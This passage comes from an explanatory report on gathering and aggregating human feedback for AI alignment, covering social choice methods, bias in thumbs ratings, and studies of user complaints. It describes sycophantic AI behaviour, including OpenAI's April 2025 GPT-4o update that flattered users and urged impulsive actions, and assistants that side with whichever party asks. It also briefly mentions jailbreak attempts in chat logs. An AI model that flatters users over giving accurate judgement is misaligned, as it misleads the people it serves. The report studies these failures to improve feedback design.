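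Nasipuri and colleagues also let each reply's score depart from the linear formula by its own amount, and find the smallest total departure that satisfies both axioms. When majorities form a cycle, they drop some majority preferences but keep all the unanimous ones. New replies have no such departures calculated for them, so the researchers also developed a way to find better weights. On a dataset of real preferences, this method reduced violations by only 16% compared with standard training.

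### Making the jury explicit

A developer can also model each rater separately and then decide whose predicted answers to count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* for online comments that raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for instance six women and six men. The software then repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would score a new comment and combines the predictions.

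The individual predictions differed from raters' actual scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that made one prediction for everyone. A version given only the raters' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so members of the same group differed from one another. The single prediction was much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Individual predictions reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

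Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that a jury's composition affects its verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the shopkeeper case, a jury with seven members from the larger group and five from the smaller one would choose A by majority vote. Replacing one member of the larger group with one from the smaller produces a tie, and replacing two makes B the winner. If changing two jurors would reverse a decision, the developer should not present it as what people in general want.

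Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to handle conflicting feedback in training. A panel could rank the replies to each prompt, and a voting rule could combine the rankings before they are used to train the reward model. Alternatively, a model could predict the ratings of a representative sample of the population, and the developer could combine the predictions. They also consider building separate systems for different groups, but this can divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions need one system for everybody.

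*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the mix of raters and the treatment of disagreement both change how a trained model behaves. It warns that even a method designed to handle diverse views loses that diversity if it ends by selecting one target answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says that widely available models have not yet adopted these social choice methods.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

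Several recent results concern what a rule can achieve when its only input is comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average satisfaction a training method can lose in the worst case. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction any system could achieve, divided by the average the trained system achieves. A distortion of 2 means people get half the average satisfaction that was possible.

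Suppose everyone values replies on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses with the same precision, β. Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 for large β. Standard training can have a distortion of about β, twice as high. More precise choices make the worst case worse because mild and strong preferences then look almost the same. At β = 20, for example, someone who values A only 0.25 more than B already picks A 99% of the time.

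Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips the reward model and searches for a system whose replies people would prefer to any other system's at least half the time. In the shopkeeper case it always chooses A. When majorities form a cycle, it mixes the options in proportions that no alternative can beat. For the 23 voters of Conitzer and colleagues, these proportions are 27% A, 64% B and 9% C. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning would do better on an ordinary dataset.

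If each rater compares A and B once and the result is 50–50, the raters may not care, or two groups may feel strongly and disagree. Developers can distinguish these cases by asking each person twice. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which kinds of preference exist in the population and how common each is. This only works if the developer records which answers came from the same person.

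### Exaggerated answers

Raters who know how a developer will combine their answers may be able to get a result they prefer by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. Honest answers would average 5, but the first rater can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view, by answering 0.

The median, or middle score, is 6 whatever the rater answers, because the other two scores are both 6. If those scores were 5 and 7, the median would be 5. Lowering a score that is already below the median doesn't change it, so the rater could move it only by answering above 5, which would push it further from 3. In general, nobody can gain by lying if each person wants the median to be as close as possible to their honest score. The disadvantage is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 55%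 of people give a reply 10 and 45% give it 0, the median is 10 and the mean is 5.5.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. In the shopkeeper case, the raters who prefer A could pretend to rank B below C. B's score would fall to 0.90 and A would win with 1.10. The other group could respond by pretending to rank C first, since they prefer C to A. C would then win with 1.45, although everyone prefers B to C.

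Removing raters' incentive to misreport their preferences can lower their average satisfaction. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategy-proof if no rater can ever benefit from misreporting. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, the limit is 1%.

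Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, and so may both of the fixed options. Ignoring dishonest ratings is also risky. The researchers construct a case in which one dishonest rater ruins the result of an existing training method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

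One compromise is to estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the system that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. Raters then gain little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each rater answers more questions. With enough raters and enough answers from each, the result approaches the best possible average. But this requires linear preferences and a system that can adjust every feature independently. An assistant can't always do that. For example, adding a warning to an email also makes it longer.

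*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two strategy-proof methods that also respect unanimous views. One holds a separate vote on each situation the assistant will face and ignores how strongly people feel. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences, which would produce A 55% of the time and B 45%. Both assume the developer already knows how to describe people's preferences with a linear formula.

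These theorems show what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. Paid raters who will never use the product have little reason to lie. The risk is greater in a public consultation, where organised groups may care strongly about the result. A median is a sensible precaution for numerical ratings in that setting.

### Asking about norms

A norm depends on what people expect of one another, so combining their personal preferences does not reveal it. The simplest approach is to ask both "Do you think the assistant should include the warning?" and "What percentage of shopkeepers would say it should?" If most people say yes but expect most others to say no, they may be misjudging each other, like the landlords who were willing to rent to unmarried couples. But respondents have little reason to think carefully about the second question.

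Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked participants to rate how socially appropriate an action is and paid them if their rating matched the one others gave. A participant who personally approves of an action but expects others to condemn it should therefore rate it as inappropriate. They tested the method with variants of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another. The measured norms, together with people's interest in money, predicted how behaviour changed between variants.

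Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found similar norms whether they asked the people dividing the money, the people receiving it or uninvolved observers. This is reassuring, since people with a stake might have skewed their answers in their own favour.

The developer must also specify whose answers participants should try to match. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) asked people born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Some had to match a participant from the same university, and others a participant with the same origin. In the shopkeeper case, asking shopkeepers to match each other could produce different norms from asking them to match their customers.

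Paying for matches gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them, so it's a poor way to learn what individuals think. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a method for that purpose. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose that 30% of people want the warning and the average prediction was 20%. Their answer scores ln(1.5), or 0.41, while the majority's scores ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. An answer pays well if it is more common than people expected, so the minority has no reason to follow the majority.

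The method rewards honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who wants the warning will usually give a higher estimate of how many people want it than someone who doesn't, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate its popularity. The mathematics assumes a large group whose members would make the same predictions if they had the same information.

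*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. People who claimed to recognise the invented items were heavily penalised in their scores, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. The invented items allowed the researchers to check honesty, which is much harder with values. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this kind and concluded that they need more testing, which is difficult because most are too complex to explain to participants.

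| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what others approve of | Whether people misjudge one another | Whether they thought carefully about it |
| Paying for matching answers | What people believe the group considers appropriate | What individuals think, or whether the shared belief is correct |
| Bayesian truth serum | What individuals think when honesty pays, and what they expect others to think | A settled opinion where a person has none |

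None of these methods determines whether an assistant should follow the norm it finds. Shopkeepers may agree that false "last chance" sales are acceptable, but their customers may have a good objection.

### OpenAI's public-input study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a large exercise of this kind, carried out to check the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to represent different opinions, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth.

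The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI instead had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the document, and compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

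The average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the model on four-fifths of the questions, or that four-fifths of the people always agreed and the rest never did. The second case would mean that the Model Spec consistently failed to reflect one group's views. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

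OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

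The study did not settle how to combine conflicting values, because OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical constraints, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. There were reasons for this review, since participants had judged each prompt separately, without considering wider risks such as mass political persuasion. But it also gave OpenAI the final say, and the company did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

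## Reading the feedback users give during ordinary use

Participants in OpenAI's study ranked replies the company prepared for them, while users of a finished product react to replies to their own requests, when they choose to. Users' feedback is cheap to collect and concerns real tasks, but the developer doesn't control who gives it or what it is about.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

Suppose the assistant has added its warning to the shopkeeper's sale email.

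| What the user does | Example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-down | No words | Which part of the reply was at fault |
| Complains | "This isn't what I wanted" | What the user wanted instead |
| Corrects the reply | "Take out the line about feeling cheated" | Whether other users would want the same change |
| Rephrases the request | "Write a short sale announcement" | Whether the reply was poor or the request was vague |
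| Presses thumbs-up or says thanks | "Great" | Whether the reply was correct, pleasant or merely obedient |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much more a correction helps a model repair a reply than a bare complaint does. They took a strong model's replies to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert errors in them. In one example, a command to delete a database's inactive users became a command to delete all its users. Two models then tried to repair the replies, with or without simulated user feedback.

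A correction raised the share of errors repaired by about 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. In a smaller test, a complaint that identified the problem without solving it added 6 points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller, while a bare "wrong" added 3 and 10. But when the planted error reversed cause and effect, a bare "wrong" lowered the larger model's success rate by 5 points.

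In real conversations, complaints are much more common than praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But 75 of those conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback, so feedback is probably less common in conversations in general.

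### Who responds and who stays silent

Many users never press the feedback button, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In an invented example, 10,000 people use an assistant in a month and 80% of them are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied ones to press it.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who press a button | 2% | 10% |
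| Button presses | 160 up | 200 down |

The developer sees 360 presses, of which only 44% are positive. In another product, dissatisfied users might simply leave. If 6% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users responded, the developer would see 480 positive presses and 40 negative ones, a score of 92%. Satisfaction is 80% in both cases. In general,

observed odds = true odds × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

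In the table, the true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1 and the ratio of response rates is 1 to 5, so the observed odds are 0.8 to 1, a score of 44%. The formula does not include the number of users, so with ten million users the score would still be 44%, with a tiny standard error.

Comparing two versions of a product is safer, as long as the ratio of response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users stays the same. If satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, the score rises from 44% to 53%, which exaggerates a real improvement. But a redesign can change the ratio. If the developer moves the thumbs-down button into a menu and only 5% of dissatisfied users now press it, the score rises from 44% to 62% even though satisfaction is still 80%. A more flattering assistant could also raise the score by making satisfied users more likely to respond.

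The developer can estimate satisfaction properly by asking a random sample of users whether they are satisfied. Suppose it asks 500 people, 450 answer, and 360 of those are satisfied. Satisfaction in the sample must lie between 72%, if all 50 people who didn't answer are dissatisfied, and 82%, if they are all satisfied. If only 300 people answer and 240 are satisfied, the range is 48% to 88%. The developer therefore often gains more from following up with the people in a small sample who didn't answer than from asking more people. It should also count users rather than button presses, because one annoyed user can press thumbs-down fifty times.

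### Two studies of feedback in chat logs

Even if a developer knows who responded, it still has to find out whether their comments lead to better replies. Two studies seem to have conflicting results on this.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* uses two collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. From each collection, the researchers took 1,000 conversations in which software had detected a complaint. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new replies for each conversation, one when given the original reply and the complaint, and another when given only the user's request.

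A reward model scored both replies. With the complaint included in its input, it gave the reply that used the complaint the higher score in 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases. Without the complaint, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. These lower figures are not very informative, because a reply that follows an instruction missing from the model's input will often look odd. But even the higher figures show no overall advantage from using the complaint.

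The researchers also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, training on replies that used the complaints gave better results than training on replies written from scratch in three of four tests, by up to 0.55 on a ten-point scale. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four tests, and in one the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what dissatisfied users meant may follow clear instructions less closely.

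Praise was also an unreliable signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS replies came from jailbreak attempts, in which users gave praise as encouragement, though the paper gives no count of these cases. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher average quality than the others. The meaning of praise therefore depends on who is using the product and why.

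All these results depend on software the researchers used to find the feedback, which did badly when they checked it against conversations they had labelled by hand. It was right about only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints and 26% of those it marked as praise. On the easier task of detecting whether a message contained any feedback, it was right about 61% of the messages it flagged. Many of the "complaints" used to rewrite replies may have been ordinary follow-up messages, which would make feedback look less useful than it is.

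Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 1,000 real complaints as well as their planted errors. Google's Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the original reply twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

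| Result on real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem repaired without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem repaired with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases in which only the revision with the complaint worked | 215 | 274 |
| In those cases, judge preferred the repaired reply | 34% | 54% |
| In those cases, judge preferred the unrepaired reply | 63% | 41% |

The complaints helped both models, but the judge often preferred the reply that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models have trouble recognising repairs they could not have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini-3-Flash judge the smaller model's revisions of the planted errors. It picked the repaired reply 88% of the time when it had been able to repair the same error unaided, and 72% when it had needed feedback. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed the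 style more and the content less, and that the judge tended to prefer stylistic changes.

The repair rates for real complaints are much less certain than those for planted errors. The judge's verdicts on whether a revision worked matched human verdicts well on the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Kappa falls when one answer is very common, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the judge was usually wrong. If the judge and the human each rated 85% of the revisions successful, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 81% of them. Still, the low kappa gives little reason to trust the judge's verdicts on individual cases, and those verdicts also determined which 215 and 274 cases went into the comparison.

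The repair test also favours feedback by design, because it checks whether a revision makes the requested change, so a revision that follows a mistaken complaint still passes. The researchers accept that the test is only an approximation for real complaints. They did not have people compare the revisions because the replies were too long and too specialised.

The two studies differ more in their explanations than in their results. In both, automated judges often failed to prefer replies that used feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* attributes this mainly to noise in the feedback, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute it to the judges. The second explanation fits the 19% and 9% figures well, but it fits the 48% and 44% figures less well because there the reward model had access to what the user had complained about.

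Differences in method may account for some of the gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote replies from scratch, it avoided any other faults in the weak original, whereas Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-8B always started from the original. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered their complaints for relevance, which probably removed many messages that weren't complaints. They did not train any models, so their results can't explain away the losses on WildBench. However, an AI judge scored that benchmark too and may share the same weakness.

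Developers currently have fairly good evidence that a complaint helps to repair the reply it is about, but only mixed evidence that training on complaints in bulk improves a model. They could test this directly by showing both revisions, unlabelled, to the users who complained and asking which one solves their problem.

### Feedback for one user and feedback for everyone

A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the developer shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this example to explain their filter, in which they asked a model whether each complaint should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and crucial omissions counted as relevant to everyone, but matters of taste and personal circumstances did not. The filter kept 48% of the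 complaints, and a human reviewer judged 86% of a sample of its decisions correct.

This filter works for factual mistakes but can discard evidence about values. If one shopkeeper writes "stop lecturing me", the filter would reasonably treat the comment as a matter of taste. If most shopkeepers write the same thing, the developer has learned something about its users in general. The developer should therefore keep such comments and measure what share of the people who received a warning made them. Factual corrections don't need counting, because whether a correction is true doesn't depend on how many users make it.

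For numerical ratings, a standard statistical formula shows how far to adapt to one user:

estimate for the user = w × (the user's average) + (1 − w) × (everyone's average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of users' true views, σ is the standard deviation of the random error in one rating, and n is the number of ratings the user has given. Suppose users rate warnings at 60 out of 100 on average, τ is 15 and σ is 20. If a shopkeeper gives one warning a score of 30, the weight w on the shopkeeper's own rating is 0.36 and the estimate of their view is 49. If the shopkeeper gives four warnings an average of 30, w is 0.69 and the estimate is 39. If all users had the same view, τ would be zero, and the developer would use the average across all users as the estimate for each one.

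### Why more ratings do not remove shared bias

A short calculation shows how soon shared bias outweighs random error. Suppose each rating equals the true value plus a shared bias b plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent ratings then misses the true value by b plus the average of the random errors. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives the mean squared error:

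mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

The cross term disappears because the random errors average zero. The errors below are for a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20, and the total is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Ratings | Random error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 5.00 |

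With 1,600 ratings, the random error falls to half a point, but the bias is still 5 points. Sixteen unbiased ratings would have a total error of 5 points, the same as an unlimited number of biased ones. A developer with thousands of ratings should usually spend additional money on reducing bias instead of collecting more ratings of the same kind.

A bias that affects two versions of a product equally cancels out when the developer compares them. If users add 5 points to every score out of politeness, the difference between the two versions' scores stays the same. The effect of flattery doesn't reliably cancel out, because one version may flatter users more than the other.

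### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over good judgement. Besides flattering them, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. It believes this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users'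 positive response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training. If users reward flattery, training on their feedback makes a model more flattering, and the model then does better in a test that uses their feedback.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it did not publish a measurement of the thumbs data's separate effect. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release if testers have serious concerns, even if user metrics look good.

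### Why people approve of flattery

Experiments support OpenAI's view that users can reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

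Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on ratings or return visits would have chosen the chatbot that made people less willing to reconcile. Asking users whether the chatbot was biased might not have helped, since Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants considered the two kinds of chatbot equally objective.

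The experiments measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not what they later did. In the discussions of real conflicts, nobody could check who was in the right, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been right. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. They found larger effects, with participants feeling 43% and 62% more in the right.

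Users who approve of a friendly reply aren't always responding to flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that compared replies giving moral advice with versions rewritten to engage more openly with the other person's view but keep the same conclusions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher and the rewritten AI replies 0.13 points higher. Developers have no obvious reason to ignore this preference about tone.

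In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four assistants that used the same model with different instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an ordinary one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first assistant ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these assistants, they rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first one at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one.

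The sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary assistant was already very agreeable. In one test it agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time, compared with about half the time expected from an assistant that ignored those opinions. A developer therefore can't assume that more flattery always brings more approval, or correct for flattery by subtracting a fixed number of points.

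Naveed and Fain did not separate tone from agreement, and they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the 0.65-point gap in satisfaction is not an estimate of bias. Part of the gap may reflect a reasonable wish for courtesy, and a developer who corrected for all of it could reward rudeness.

### When effort lowers the rating

Users can also undervalue help that makes them work harder. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Microsoft researchers Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 297 people each write two business or policy briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group used a version of the assistant that asked them to specify their goals and divide up the task before it wrote a draft. The other group used an ordinary chat window.

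The planning questions improved the briefs by 0.29 standard deviations, but the people who answered them rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported a higher mental load. A developer who looked only at the helpfulness ratings would have removed the questions. Both groups used the ordinary version for the second brief. Those who had previously answered the planning questions still wrote better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and their mental load was no longer significantly higher.

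The researchers did not preregister the study, and their main quality scores came from a language model that scored all the briefs. People rated 107 of the briefs, and their ratings also favoured the group with planning questions. However, the lower helpfulness ratings may not have been mistaken. The group with planning questions spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and some people may reasonably think a modest improvement isn't worth 12 extra minutes. Nobody used both versions for the same brief, so participants couldn't see what the extra time had gained them.

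### Three ways to reduce the bias

One remedy is to ask users later, once they have seen the consequences. The developer could ask the shopkeeper about the warning after the second sale, when customers have had a chance to complain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

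Many users don't answer delayed questions either. About half of the participants in the Microsoft experiment returned for a survey three days later. Among those who had used the ordinary chat window, 46% could name the topic of their first brief. The developer should therefore show people the original reply again, and offer enough payment or reminders to get answers from most of the sample. Even then, delay won't help if flattery has changed someone's mind. If a chatbot has convinced someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still be grateful for its advice a month later.

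Another remedy is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as whether the code runs, whether a correction is true, or how independent readers grade a brief. Naveed and Fain did this in a separate experiment where 198 people revised emails with advice from one of the four assistants. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, so there was no evidence that the accuracy-first assistant gave worse advice. However, the emails may have been too easy to revise for a difference to show.

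Outcome measures need checking too. Polish may raise a score more than substance does, as apparently happened with the judge in the study of complaints. Kewenig and colleagues found that headings and other formatting influenced their AI scorer, so they removed the formatting before scoring. On questions of value, choosing which outcome to measure is itself a value judgement. For example, the developer counts the shopkeeper's interests if it judges the warning by sales, and the customers' interests if it judges it by their complaints.

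A third remedy is blind comparison, in which people choose between two replies without knowing which system wrote them. This removes the effects of brand loyalty and dislike of change, but not of flattery, which works even on people who don't know its source. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from a person or from an AI did not significantly change how flattery affected their judgement. Somebody with no stake in the matter should therefore make the comparison. A different shopkeeper could judge the two emails, for instance, or a stranger could judge the advice about a quarrel.

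A developer can also test whether the advice depends on who is asking. Naveed and Fain gave each assistant 1,591 conflicts, described once from each side. The ordinary assistant told both people they were not at fault in 25% of the conflicts, the accuracy-first one in 19% and the most sycophantic one in 63%. This test needs no user ratings, so users' liking for flattery can't affect it.

These remedies take more work per answer than a button press, so a developer will usually apply them to a small sample and use it to estimate the bias in the rest. Suppose that ratings from ordinary use average 70, and that 400 delayed, blind ratings of the same replies average 65 with a standard deviation of 20. If the delayed ratings are unbiased, the ordinary ratings are about 5 points too high, with a standard error of 1, and the developer can subtract 5 from the ratings of similar replies. The developer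 needs a new sample for each new version of the assistant, because a version that flatters more might have a bias of 10, and subtracting 5 would leave its ratings 5 points too high.

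## Deciding whether words or behaviour are better evidence

Suppose 70% of shopkeepers say in a survey that they want the assistant to warn them about misleading claims, but usage logs show that 80% delete the warning. A developer who trusts the survey will keep the warning, and one who trusts the logs will remove it. Before choosing, a developer needs to know why the shopkeepers' words and behaviour differ.

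### Why people say one thing and do another

Behaviour usually requires some effort or sacrifice. A shopkeeper who rewrites a sale announcement to make it honest spends time on it and may lose sales, so few people would do it just to look good. A survey answer requires neither, so it is easy to claim to care about honest advertising.

This doesn't mean that people always say what sounds best. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested whether people adjust their answers to suit the researchers, in one case by asking 752 people to judge a moral dilemma about animal research. It found no evidence that people did this. But people may also give respectable answers because they want to think well of themselves, and such an experiment wouldn't detect that because it would affect every group equally.

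The main weakness of behaviour as evidence is that one action can have many causes. The log records that a shopkeeper deleted the warning, but not why. Some shopkeepers delete it out of habit or because they are in a hurry. Some don't know that customers complain about false "last chance" sales. Others want the warning in a separate window, which the product doesn't offer. Even shopkeepers who took the warning seriously and corrected the offer have to delete the warning before sending the email to customers.

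People can say which of these reasons applied. They can also describe options that don't exist yet and aims they are failing to pursue. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that learned only from her behaviour would offer to do more of her homework.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

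Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of people who do more of something than they want to. They compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

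In the model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gains v on average from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

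The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and stays away if it expects the benefit to be negative.

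Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 items | 5 |
| 50% | 6 items | 4 |
| 75% | 8 items | 2 |
| 83% | 10 items | 0 |
| 90% | User stays away | 0 |

The session doubles in length while the benefit falls from 5 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, sessions are longest at exactly the value of p where the benefit reaches zero. A platform that measured only session length would see it rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

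Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If p stays at zero and better content raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session again grows from 5 items to 10, but the benefit also rises from 5 to 10. Someone who sees only session length can't tell this platform from the one whose users gain nothing.

Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable for the reflective self. Suppose v equals 2 + 0.8p in the example. As p rises from zero to 50%, the benefit increases from 5 to 6. It then declines, reaching zero when p is about 90% and sessions average nearly 14 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the benefit only up to a point, and the platform can't tell where that point is.

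Good intentions don't solve the problem, because the platform in this model already aims only to benefit its users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a small amount of additional data could help a platform work out what kind of content it has. Their model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which someone who enjoys an aimless evening online might dispute. It also doesn't show how often real platforms are in each situation.

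### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to teach it what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how hard this is. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start on an item, but their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm tries to maximise the total time the user spends. For example, a person might want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

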